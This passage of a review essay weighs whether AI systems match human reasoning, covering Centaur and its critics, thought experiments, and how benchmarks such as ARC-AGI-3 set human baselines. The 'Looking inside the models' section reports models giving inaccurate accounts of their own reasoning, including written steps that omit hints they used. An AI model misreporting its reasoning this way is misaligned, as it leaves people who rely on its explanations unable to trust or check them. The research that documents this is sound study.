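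Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. It still predicted people well when the story in a familiar task changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and on a differently structured task with three options. Their hardest test is the most relevant here because it used logical reasoning questions based on the American law school admission test, and the team had deliberately left logical reasoning out of Psych-101. Centaur scored 1.65, compared with 1.92 for Llama (lower is better). However, questions on that admission test normally have five options, and giving each option equal probability scores ln 5, or about 1.61. If the participants had all five options, Centaur predicted their answers slightly worse than equal probabilities would have. Centaur is therefore much better evidence about learning and simple choices, which make up most of Psych-101,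 than about deduction.

Some of the evidence goes beyond choices. Centaur's uncertainty about a response predicted how long people took to make it better than Llama's uncertainty did. Centaur's internal activity was also better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of people doing one of the tasks. This is suggestive, but a brain and a network that both keep track of the last reward will have correlated activity even if they use that information differently.

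### The argument over shortcuts

Other researchers soon suspected that Centaur was taking a shortcut. People's choices in a long experiment are fairly repetitive, so a model can predict many of them from earlier choices without knowing what the experiment is about. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), found that Centaur beat the specialised models in some tasks even without the task description. In other tasks, it fell behind them without the earlier choices.

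In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) altered the text of the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks with no instructions or with the misleading order, and on two tasks with only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

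Their result with only the choices is the strongest evidence for this, since nothing in that text describes a task. The other two results are weaker. In one of the tasks, the remaining text still includes lines about how leafy a tree was, which key was pressed and the points that followed, and a careful human reader could work out the rules from those. The instruction to output J is an odd test for a model meant to predict what a participant will do. In the record, the participant keeps choosing other letters, so a sensible reader would stop expecting that person to follow the instruction. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than in any of the changed conditions, which a pure shortcut would not explain.

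Oh and Gobet tested the idea more systematically on fourteen smaller models that they trained on the same data. When they replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned, by the researchers' measure, and their predictions became worse than chance. These models couldn't predict well from earlier choices alone. Shuffling the trials made no difference where they were independent, but it did where their order depended on earlier responses, as one would hope. The experiments didn't test Centaur itself, which might use the text differently because it is larger.

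Oh and Gobet also found that a good fit on familiar experiments shows less about a model than it seems to. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their 70-billion-parameter reconstruction of Centaur at predicting the choices of new participants in the Psych-101 experiments. But on eighteen experiments outside Psych-101, only three of the fourteen models trained on human choices beat the best model without that training.

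Other critics accept Centaur's predictions but deny that they explain anything. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves very implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. The critics' examples, as reported in O'Grady's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (2025), include recalling far more digits than any person can and reacting at superhuman speed. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a comment by Peter Pirolli and several colleagues, goes further and calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

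Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, argue that Centaur performs only one task. They imagine a demon that can describe any experiment exactly, including the procedure that the participant follows. The demon would see Centaur do the same thing in all 160 of its experiments, which is to read the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and supply the next word.

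This argument depends on the level of description. One could also say that a human participant does the same thing in every task, which is to turn sensory signals into finger movements. Orr and colleagues describe Centaur by the general operation of its network, but they allow people to have a different program for each task. Centaur may have different programs too, with different internal steps for remembering letters and for choosing between lotteries, but we would have to look inside the network to find out. The argument does show that good predictions on 160 experiments don't prove that the model does 160 different things.

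Centaur's creators had not replied to Liu and Ding's criticism when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the criticism covers only four tasks and so doesn't refute the wider programme, but that it does shift the burden of proof.

Their original paper also describes a use for Centaur that doesn't require it to work like a mind. The team wanted to know how people use several experts' ratings to choose between two products. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people count the positive ratings and follow the best expert only to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur had predicted and this rule had not. In all of them, people had followed the best expert against the majority. A revised rule that blends the two strategies predicted choices as well as Centaur did, and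 a person can understand it. Oh and Gobet also recommend using such models this way, to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable and so how much a theory still has to explain.

### Whether correct output is enough

The dispute about Centaur concerns a model of people, but the same question arises for systems that just solve problems. Chen and colleagues hold that what a system can do is good enough evidence of general intelligence. They argue that we infer a colleague's understanding of her subject from how she talks and solves problems, without looking inside her head. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they add, "The same applies to artificial systems." Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, or abduction. Intelligence best explains certain behaviour in people, and the best models now behave in comparable ways, so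 intelligence probably best explains the models' behaviour too.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation of a certain length, all written in advance by programmers. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. It would do very well in Turing's game, but it only looks up its replies. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

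Nobody could build this machine. Five minutes of typing is about 1,500 characters. If grammar and sense leave only two equally likely options for each character, which is roughly what estimates of the predictability of English suggest, there are still 2^1500 possible conversations, or about 10^451. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous, calls this true but beside the point. He argues that once we know an unintelligent system could in principle behave correctly, how large it must be is an open question, and language models may show that it can be quite small.

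Block's machine refutes the view that intelligence is nothing more than the right behaviour. It is a weaker objection to inferring intelligence from behaviour, because its lookup table would need more atoms than exist and so is a poor explanation of what a real system does. When a model solves a new problem, it can't have looked up the answer, so some more compact procedure must have produced it. But many test problems are not new. Subasioglu and Subasioglu point out that a score reflects both a system's capacity and what was in its training data, and that outsiders can't separate the two because companies don't publish that data. A partial lookup table is therefore a realistic explanation of some high scores.

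Maudlin also thinks we are right to judge people and machines differently. He can usually tell at a glance that an item in a grocery shop is a piece of fruit, but a glance would no longer be enough if he learned that many people had spent a long time making convincing imitations and that the shop might sell them. Similarly, knowing that an answer came from an unaided human brain is evidence about how it was produced. An inference to the best explanation has to use all the available evidence, and Maudlin is right that this includes a system's origin, although Chen and colleagues would call the different treatment a bias. Origin should count for less as models succeed on problems further from anything in their training.

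Vannacci's published reply (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, is more radical. He says that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two comparable black boxes, when only the human mind is one. He argues that we built language models and know that they predict text by statistical optimisation, and that this mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour without adding intelligence. To establish artificial general intelligence, in his view, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

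No machine could pass that test, because every machine's behaviour can be fully explained by its mechanism. People would fail it too if neuroscientists fully explained the brain, and nobody would conclude that people don't reason. "It predicts the next word" also describes what training rewards, at Marr's computational level, and not the steps a model uses to predict well. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that calling models "just next-token predictors" doesn't by itself show that they lack cognition. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building capable systems. People and models do differ, as Vannacci says, but the difference is the opposite of the one his argument requires, because researchers can inspect and alter every number in a model and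 can't do anything similar to a brain.

John Searle's Chinese room argument, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), would still apply even if we had a complete account of the steps in human reasoning. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match the symbols by shape and pass back what they read as excellent answers. He understands none of it, and Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. The best-known objection is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. His critics answer that he would then contain two systems, only one of which could report in English.

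Searle grants that the answers are excellent, so his argument doesn't count against a claim about answers or errors. It doesn't count against a claim about procedure either, because he considers a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain and still denies that it understands. He thinks understanding depends on the physical powers of the brain. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, similarly holds that computation can't understand anything. If they are right, a machine might pass every test of reasoning and have no understanding. Anyone who wants "human reasoning" to include understanding in this sense should say so, because no experiment on a machine's behaviour could then confirm or refute the claim that it reproduces human reasoning.

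Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, prefer to ask whether machine reasoning is human-level rather than human-like. Reasoning models imitate a person thinking aloud. By writing down steps, testing them and trying again after errors, they reach answers that they could not have produced at once. Kempt and Lavie in effect treat reasoning like calculation, which still gives the right sum when simulated, unlike a storm, which makes nobody wet. They see the models' reasoning as a subset of what people do, and as brittle because the models lack common sense and experience of the world. Their case depends on the written steps helping to produce the answer, which researchers can test.

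### Looking inside the models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced some of the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found internal activity representing Texas before it answered "Austin". When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the state as an intermediate step and had not simply associated Dallas with Austin. This is close to what Nwadike and colleagues mean by reasoning, and it counts against the idea that such models only look things up.

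The same researchers found a less human procedure for adding 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another determined its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method that schools teach, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The model had learned to add and to explain addition from different evidence, and its explanation did not match its procedure. These examples come from a small model that is now old, and the researchers said that their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

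A model's written reasoning can also be misleading. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. Reasoning models disclose such influences more often, but still omit them in most cases. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and looked at the cases where a model had clearly used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

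People would not do very well on such a test either. In 1975 Wason and Evans asked participants to explain their choices in the card puzzle. When the rule contained "not", most participants chose the cards it mentioned, which was correct, and said they were trying to prove the rule false. When it didn't, the same people again chose the cards it mentioned, which was now wrong, and said they were trying to prove it true. They seem to have made up the explanations to fit choices they had made for another reason. So if a machine gives an inaccurate account of its own reasoning, that doesn't show it is unlike a person, and may even be a similarity.

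Written steps can still be essential on long problems. Kempt and Lavie cite work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showing that models can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write out intermediate steps than when they must answer at once. In the experiments with hints, a model could get the answer without the steps, so it could leave out what had influenced it. Such omissions are harder in a long proof, where each line depends on the one before. A tester can check whether a model relies on a step by changing or deleting that step and seeing whether the answer changes.

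### Which match a claim needs

Someone who uses a machine to prove theorems or check contracts needs correct answers, so any human errors it shares are faults. The procedure matters indirectly, because knowing how a machine got a thousand contracts right helps to predict whether it will get an unusual one right. The kinds of errors it makes also matter, even if they are rare, because human reviewers are used to looking for the mistakes that human lawyers make and may miss others.

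A company that wants to know where customers will misread a form needs a machine that misreads it in the same places and about as often as they do. Musslick notes that such a simulator can be a valuable stand-in for participants even if nobody understands how it works. But Oh and Gobet's results on new experiments suggest that it still needs checking against real people whenever the task differs from those it was trained on.

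A scientist who wants to explain human reasoning needs a model's procedure to match the human one, at least in outline. This is why Bowers and colleagues can accept Centaur's predictions and remain unimpressed. A doctor or safety team that relies on a model's written reasoning needs the written steps to match what the model computed, whether or not a person would have taken the same steps.

Some uses need two kinds of match. A good mathematics tutor must get the right answer and also recognise that a pupil who writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has added the numerators and denominators separately. A machine tutor must therefore predict human errors without making them, so showing that it is ready requires one test of its own answers and another of its predictions about pupils.

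## Choosing the human standard and the pass mark

Anyone who says that a machine reasons as well as people do has to say which people, and how close the machine must come. In mathematics, the choice of people makes a large difference. A median adult can work out a discount and perhaps solve a simple equation, while a well-educated one may remember some calculus. An expert does original research, usually in one speciality, and the best person alive in that speciality solves problems that the other experts cannot. People working together can do still more. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry in algebra, was written by about a hundred mathematicians and fills more than ten thousand pages.

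Nobody is an expert in every field, so "as good as an expert in each field" describes a superhuman system, although it sounds only slightly more demanding than "as good as an expert". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult as their standard and reject the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults because that standard would be superhuman.

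The median adult is a weak standard for specialised work, because most adults can't do it at all. A machine that can translate only five words of Finnish can beat the median adult at that task. A hospital that wants to know whether a system can read its scans should compare it with radiologists.

### Schooling and culture

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level" has no definite meaning because people differ so much in culture, education and access to tools. He offers no data on these differences, but psychologists have plenty.

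*Cognitive Development* (1976) describes Alexander Luria's interviews in 1931 and 1932 with villagers in Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school. Luria told people that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north and always has snow. Then he asked what colour the bears there are. One man replied that he had only ever seen a black bear, and that people in his village did not talk about what they had not seen. Villagers with a little schooling usually answered "white" at once.

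Luria concluded that unschooled people had not learned to reason from premises alone. Later work suggests that they could do the logic but often declined to take a stranger's premises as given. In *Modes of Thinking and Ways of Speaking* (1977), Sylvia Scribner compared results from Liberia and Mexico. People with schooling did far better than those without, and about equally well in each culture. Unschooled adults did only a little better than guessing, but when they justified an answer by the premises rather than their own experience, it was nearly always right. Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris, in *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* (2005), found that Brazilian adults with little or no schooling reasoned more logically when the researchers set the problem on another planet, where nobody's experience applied.

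A syllogism test therefore partly measures whether people accept the conventions of an exam. Schooling also seems to improve performance more broadly. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people. The studies used events such as changes in the school leaving age to separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of able children to stay in school longer. Each extra year of schooling raised IQ by roughly one to five points, on a scale where about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115.

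Culture can affect reasoning even among students. In *Cultural Preferences for Formal Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (2002), Ara Norenzayan and colleagues found that Korean and American students judged abstract arguments equally well, but the Korean students gave more weight to whether a conclusion was believable. Median performance also changes over time. Average IQ scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, so a machine that matched the median adult of 1950 might not have matched the median adult of 2000.

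Majumdar is right that "human" alone doesn't specify a level of performance. A tester can specify one by naming a sample and describing who the participants were, how much schooling they had, and where and when they took the test.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, has unusually good public data on people, and it shows how easily readers can misunderstand a human score. The ARC Prize Foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), participants received $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each environment they solved. They got no instructions and one attempt at each environment. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes and made them stop after 30.

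About ten people tried each environment. If fewer than two of them completed every level, the developers revised or dropped it. The foundation tested 414 candidate environments this way and ended up with 135. Its claim that people can solve 100% of them therefore follows from how it chose them.

An environment can pass this filter even if most people can't solve it. If one person in five can solve it, the chance that at least two of ten testers will do so is about 62%. If only one in ten can, the chance is about 26%.

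ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public environments. Several quite different figures for human performance come out of the same table:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How many environments did at least two people solve? | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| How many attempts succeeded? | 145 of 342 (42%) |
| How many environments did more than half of the players solve? | 6 of 25 (24%) |
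| What was the highest success rate? | 10 of 10 |
| What was the lowest success rate? | 2 of 14 |

The 42% isn't a perfect measure of ability either. Across all the candidate environments, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so many people gave up long before the time limit, and some might have succeeded if success had paid more than $5. But the private environments that the foundation uses for official scores are harder than the public ones, so the success rate on them is probably lower.

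The 100% also combines the successes of many people. Participants got through about nine environments in a session, and nobody has shown that any one of them could solve all 25. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), whose own system has since scored 100% on the public set, point out in *Tycho* that the public files don't identify the same player from one game to the next, so nobody can calculate an individual's total. "Solvable by humans" is therefore a small-scale measure of what people can do collectively.

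When the benchmark came out, the foundation contrasted this 100% with scores below 1% for the best AI systems. The comparison exaggerated the gap, because the human figure is the share of environments that at least two people solved, while the AI figure is a single system's average efficiency score. There was still a real gap, since the systems could barely play.

### The median of those who finished

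The efficiency score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline. The score for a level is (baseline ÷ actions)², so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and a system gets zero for any level it fails to complete.

The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level, but the foundation later replaced this with the median player. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) dates the change to 14 April 2026. The foundation explained that a lucky early choice could produce an unusually short solution, which then set the standard for everyone else. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. The foundation estimated that the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

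The new baseline is less typical than "median" suggests, because it includes only players who completed the level. ARC Prize specifies the "upper median", which is third place if four or five people finish. Suppose ten people try a level and four complete it, in 20, 30, 45 and 80 actions. The new baseline is 45, although the median of all ten players would be someone who never finished. The old baseline would be 30, so a system that took 45 actions would have scored 44% under the old rule and scores 100% now.

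A LessWrong user, momom2, calls the comparison "basically p-hacking" and estimates from the published graphs that the average person would score 40–80%. The accusation is too strong, because the foundation published its selection rule and the data that make this criticism possible, but the estimate is plausible. Five of the public environments had ten plays each, and for these the table shows how far every player got. If every completed level had earned full marks, these players would have averaged 67%. Their real average must have been lower, because many took more actions than the baseline.

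A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore a higher standard than the average person's performance. It means roughly that a system solves every level as efficiently as a typical person among those who solved that level.

### Ten scores and one total

ARC-AGI-3 covers a fairly narrow range of tasks. Supporting a claim about general ability also requires combining scores from very different tests, and the method used can determine whether a system passes.

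Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many tests vary together. They chose ten broad domains and gave each a weight of 10%, so their scores are easy to show as marks out of ten:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
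| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things. In a typical test question, the system must summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. These scores are now historical, because the project's website still gives no scores for later models.

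The standard is also higher than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Sample questions require test-takers to give the molecular geometry of sulphur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the value of *k* that makes an integral equal 1. Many graduates would miss at least one of these. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list.

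A claim about reasoning alone should use GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning, which was 7 out of 10, rather than its total of 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and reasoning about other minds, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation. The adaptation test requires working out an unstated rule for sorting cards, with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

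Adding up the marks lets a strength in one domain offset a weakness in another, which Hendrycks and colleagues warn can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the mark for every domain.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a single number that penalises uneven profiles. He starts from a family of averages:

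M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, M(p) approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. As *p* becomes very negative, M(p) approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

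| Way of combining | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's combined score | 7% | 24% |

The first three rows use the latest version of Hendrycks and colleagues' scores. Fourati used an earlier version, in which GPT-5's total was 58%. With the latest scores, his combined figure would be about 22% if scores of zero counted as exactly zero.

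A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, but he reports 16% for GPT-5 because he replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. With the latest scores, that substitution gives 15%, while replacing the zero with 1% of full marks would give 39%. Nobody can measure long-term memory precisely enough to tell one millionth from 1%, so when a profile contains a zero, the geometric mean mostly reflects an arbitrary choice of replacement value.

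Fourati supports his combined score by comparing it with other benchmarks. For example, versions of GPT-5 scored 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, which is closer to his 24% for the model than to 58%. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages from unrelated tests to agree.

Using the lowest score avoids the problem with zeros, but the result depends on how finely the tester divides the list. GPT-5 scores 70% on reasoning as a single domain, but its lowest score is zero if the five parts of reasoning count separately, because of the card-sorting test. With a long enough list, almost any person would also fail at least one item.

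It would be better to ask which weaknesses limit performance on the task at hand. People with poor memories take notes, and developers can compensate for a language model's weak memory by putting a whole code library into its input. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they fail when a job requires weeks of accumulated experience. A tester can check this by setting jobs of different lengths. If a system with notes does as well as people over an afternoon but falls behind over a month, its weak memory limits it only on the longer job.

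### Percentiles in place of a total

In DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. They propose giving an AI system and a large, demographically representative sample of adults the same tasks, instructions and tools. The adults must have at least finished upper secondary school (equivalent to a US high-school diploma). A system's result for each of ten cognitive faculties is the percentage of the sample it outperforms, and the framework doesn't combine these results into a total.

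They chose this baseline because adults typically develop many everyday abilities through formal education. Given the findings on syllogisms, the choice is sensible, but it leaves out hundreds of millions of adults. A system could score below this median and still beat the median of all adults.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system that falls below the median on one or more of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

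A system above the median on all ten faculties would do something few people can. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and scores that follow a bell curve, only one person in eleven would be.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system with such a result would match the abilities of at least half the sample, which is true for each faculty taken separately. But by the same arithmetic, a system only just above each median would match just one person in eleven on all ten faculties at once, because nearly everyone else would be better on at least one.

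Setting the pass mark at the 99th percentile requires a large sample, because a random group of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1% of the population. The best score in the sample would be a stricter pass mark, but Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. Percentiles also don't measure how far ahead a system is. A calculator slightly faster than the fastest person and one a million times faster would both outperform 100% of the sample.

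### Whether human abilities are the right list

Psychologists find ability factors by giving many tests to many people and looking for scores that rise and fall together. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, which suggests a shared verbal ability. These factors describe how people differ. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that such a factor need not correspond to anything that operates inside a single person. There is even less reason to expect it to correspond to anything that operates inside a machine.

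Factor analysis also misses abilities that nearly everyone has. Almost any adult can recognise a kettle from an odd angle, so people differ too little in this skill for the analysis to detect it, but a machine might lack it. Burnell and colleagues, who drew on experiments and brain research as well as studies of differences between people, accept that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines and that machines may have abilities people lack. Language models, for example, take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it.

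The usual reply is that a list of human abilities describes the target rather than the machine, so tests of whether a system matches people should cover what people can do, however the system does it. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac also found, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), that models that score well on one kind of test tend to score well on others, as people do. But this pattern describes differences between models, many of which come from their size and training, so the original objection applies to it too.

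The reply justifies using human abilities to decide what to test, but not treating a short test as a guide to the rest of an ability. A person who can solve hard deduction problems can almost certainly work out a card-sorting rule, so a psychologist can often skip the second test. But GPT-5 got full marks for deduction and zero for card sorting. To claim that a machine has a whole ability, a tester should therefore sample that ability much more widely than a test designed for people would.

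### How the wording changed experts' forecasts

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others forecast when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

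An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions also asked what would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it. The 69-year difference is therefore hard to justify. The occupation question followed others about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have led people to think of more obstacles. The forecast for tasks had come forward by only 13 years since the previous survey in 2022, despite the release of ChatGPT in between, so the choice of wording made about five times as much difference as the year of the survey.

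Later surveys have used other groups and standards. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence, the AI Impacts term for machines doing every task, by 2030. Epoch AI characterises the respondents roughly as junior AI professionals, many of whom worried about extremely bad outcomes, so they were very different from the researchers of 2023.

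In 2026, a regular panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public considered a more exact target, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median forecast was 2050, three years later than the 2023 forecast for every task, even though this target excludes physical work. The panel was also predicting when more than half of its own members would agree that such a system exists, so the date allows for the time they might take to be convinced.

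## Choosing the tests and the conditions

The panel's target for 2050 specifies the tasks, the level of performance and a limit on what the system may cost to run. Any claim that a machine matches human reasoning needs the same three things. A task distribution is the set of tasks the claim covers and how often each kind occurs. A scoring rule turns each attempt into a number. A resource budget limits what the system may use, such as time, computing power, practice and tools.

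Majumdar combines them in a formula for a system's average performance:

G_μ(A; B) = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)]

A is the system, B is the budget and τ is a single task. Π(τ, A; B) is the score, between 0 and 1, that A gets on the task without exceeding B. The task distribution is μ, and E_{τ∼μ} means the average over tasks drawn from it. For a finite list of tasks, we compute this average by multiplying each task's score by its probability under μ and adding the results.

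Suppose a system scores 0.95 on written problems and 0.40 on problems with diagrams. Its average is 0.895 in a course where 10% of the problems have diagrams, and 0.675 in a course where half do. If the pass mark is 0.8, it passes the first course and fails the second. Changing the time limit can have a similar effect, for instance if the system needs ten minutes per problem and is allowed only one.

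An average can also hide rare failures, so Majumdar defines a second measure, the highest score the system reaches on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the tasks. In the first course, this score is 0.95 if δ is 10%, but only 0.40 if δ is 5%.

Majumdar concludes that "this system is AGI" is undefined, rather than false, until someone specifies the tasks, the scoring and the budget, and he calls forecasts of AGI that omit these a category error. This goes a little too far, because a claim that doesn't mention a distribution can still be clear. It could mean that the system does well on every task, since Majumdar proves that a system's lowest average score over all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task. No system or person could meet that standard if the list of tasks is long. A tester can also name a range of distributions, as Majumdar allows. For example, the system above passes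 in any course where no more than a quarter of the problems have diagrams.

### Whether small shifts destroy generality

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can destroy generality. Whether this is true depends on how we measure the change and define generality.

His theorem uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tasks. If the distance is e, the average score can change by at most e, so a 1% shift can't lower the average by more than one percentage point. The average score is the area under a graph that shows, for each t between 0 and 1, the share of tasks on which the system scores at least t. The shift changes each share by at most e, so it changes the area by at most e.

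The theorem is about a different property, which Majumdar calls breadth. A system has breadth if it reaches a required score on at least 1 − δ of the tasks. His proof mixes in a share η of a task that the system fails. The system then fails at least η of the time, so it loses breadth if η is greater than δ. But if the claim tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, the proof requires a shift of more than 5%, which isn't arbitrarily small.

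More generally, the shift has to be larger than the gap between the tolerated failure rate and the actual one. A tiny shift is enough only if the actual rate is already close to the tolerated rate or the claim tolerates no failures. Majumdar's robustness theorem has a similar problem, because its proof works only when the tolerated failure rate is zero.

A better case for fragility needs a different measure of distance. Total variation ignores how similar two tasks are, so a test that rewords every question can be at the maximum distance of 1 from the original. Wasserstein distance, which Majumdar defines but doesn't use in this theorem, accounts for that similarity, so the reworded test may be very close to the original. The average could still fall from 1 to 0 if the system depended on the exact wording. We can't work out mathematically whether it does, so a tester has to reword the questions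 and test the system on them.

### Why nobody can certify generality in general

Majumdar's argument about certification uses a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can always determine from a program's code whether the program has it.

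No procedure can always recognise a general reasoner. For any program P, we could build a system that first runs P, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like some known general reasoner. This system is a general reasoner if P eventually stops, but it never answers anything if P runs forever. We could therefore use a procedure that always recognised general reasoners to determine whether P stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

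This rules out a certifier that is right about every possible program, but not a proof about one particular system. The argument is also weaker when applied to Majumdar's own definition, because that definition includes a budget. If the budget limits the number of steps, a tester can run the system until it answers or uses up the budget, and a system that is still running P at that point fails. If the tester can also list the tasks and their probabilities, a computer could in principle calculate the average score to any desired accuracy, so only a score exactly on the pass mark might remain undecided.

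In practice, testers use a sample of tasks. If n tasks are drawn independently and scored between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the sample average is wrong by t or more to at most 2e^(−2nt²). With 1,000 tasks, the sample average will be within about 4.3 percentage points of the true average at least 95% of the time. With 55 tasks, the margin is about 18 points, although it can be much narrower if the scores vary little. A system that gets 300 tasks right in a row probably fails less than 1% of the time, because a system with a 1% failure rate would have only a 5% chance of getting them all right.

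These calculations assume that the tester drew the tasks at random from the distribution the claim is about. Most benchmarks contain tasks that somebody wrote or selected, so the statistics apply to other tasks written or selected in the same way. They don't establish construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether success on a test indicates the ability it is named after.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores went from under 1% to 100%

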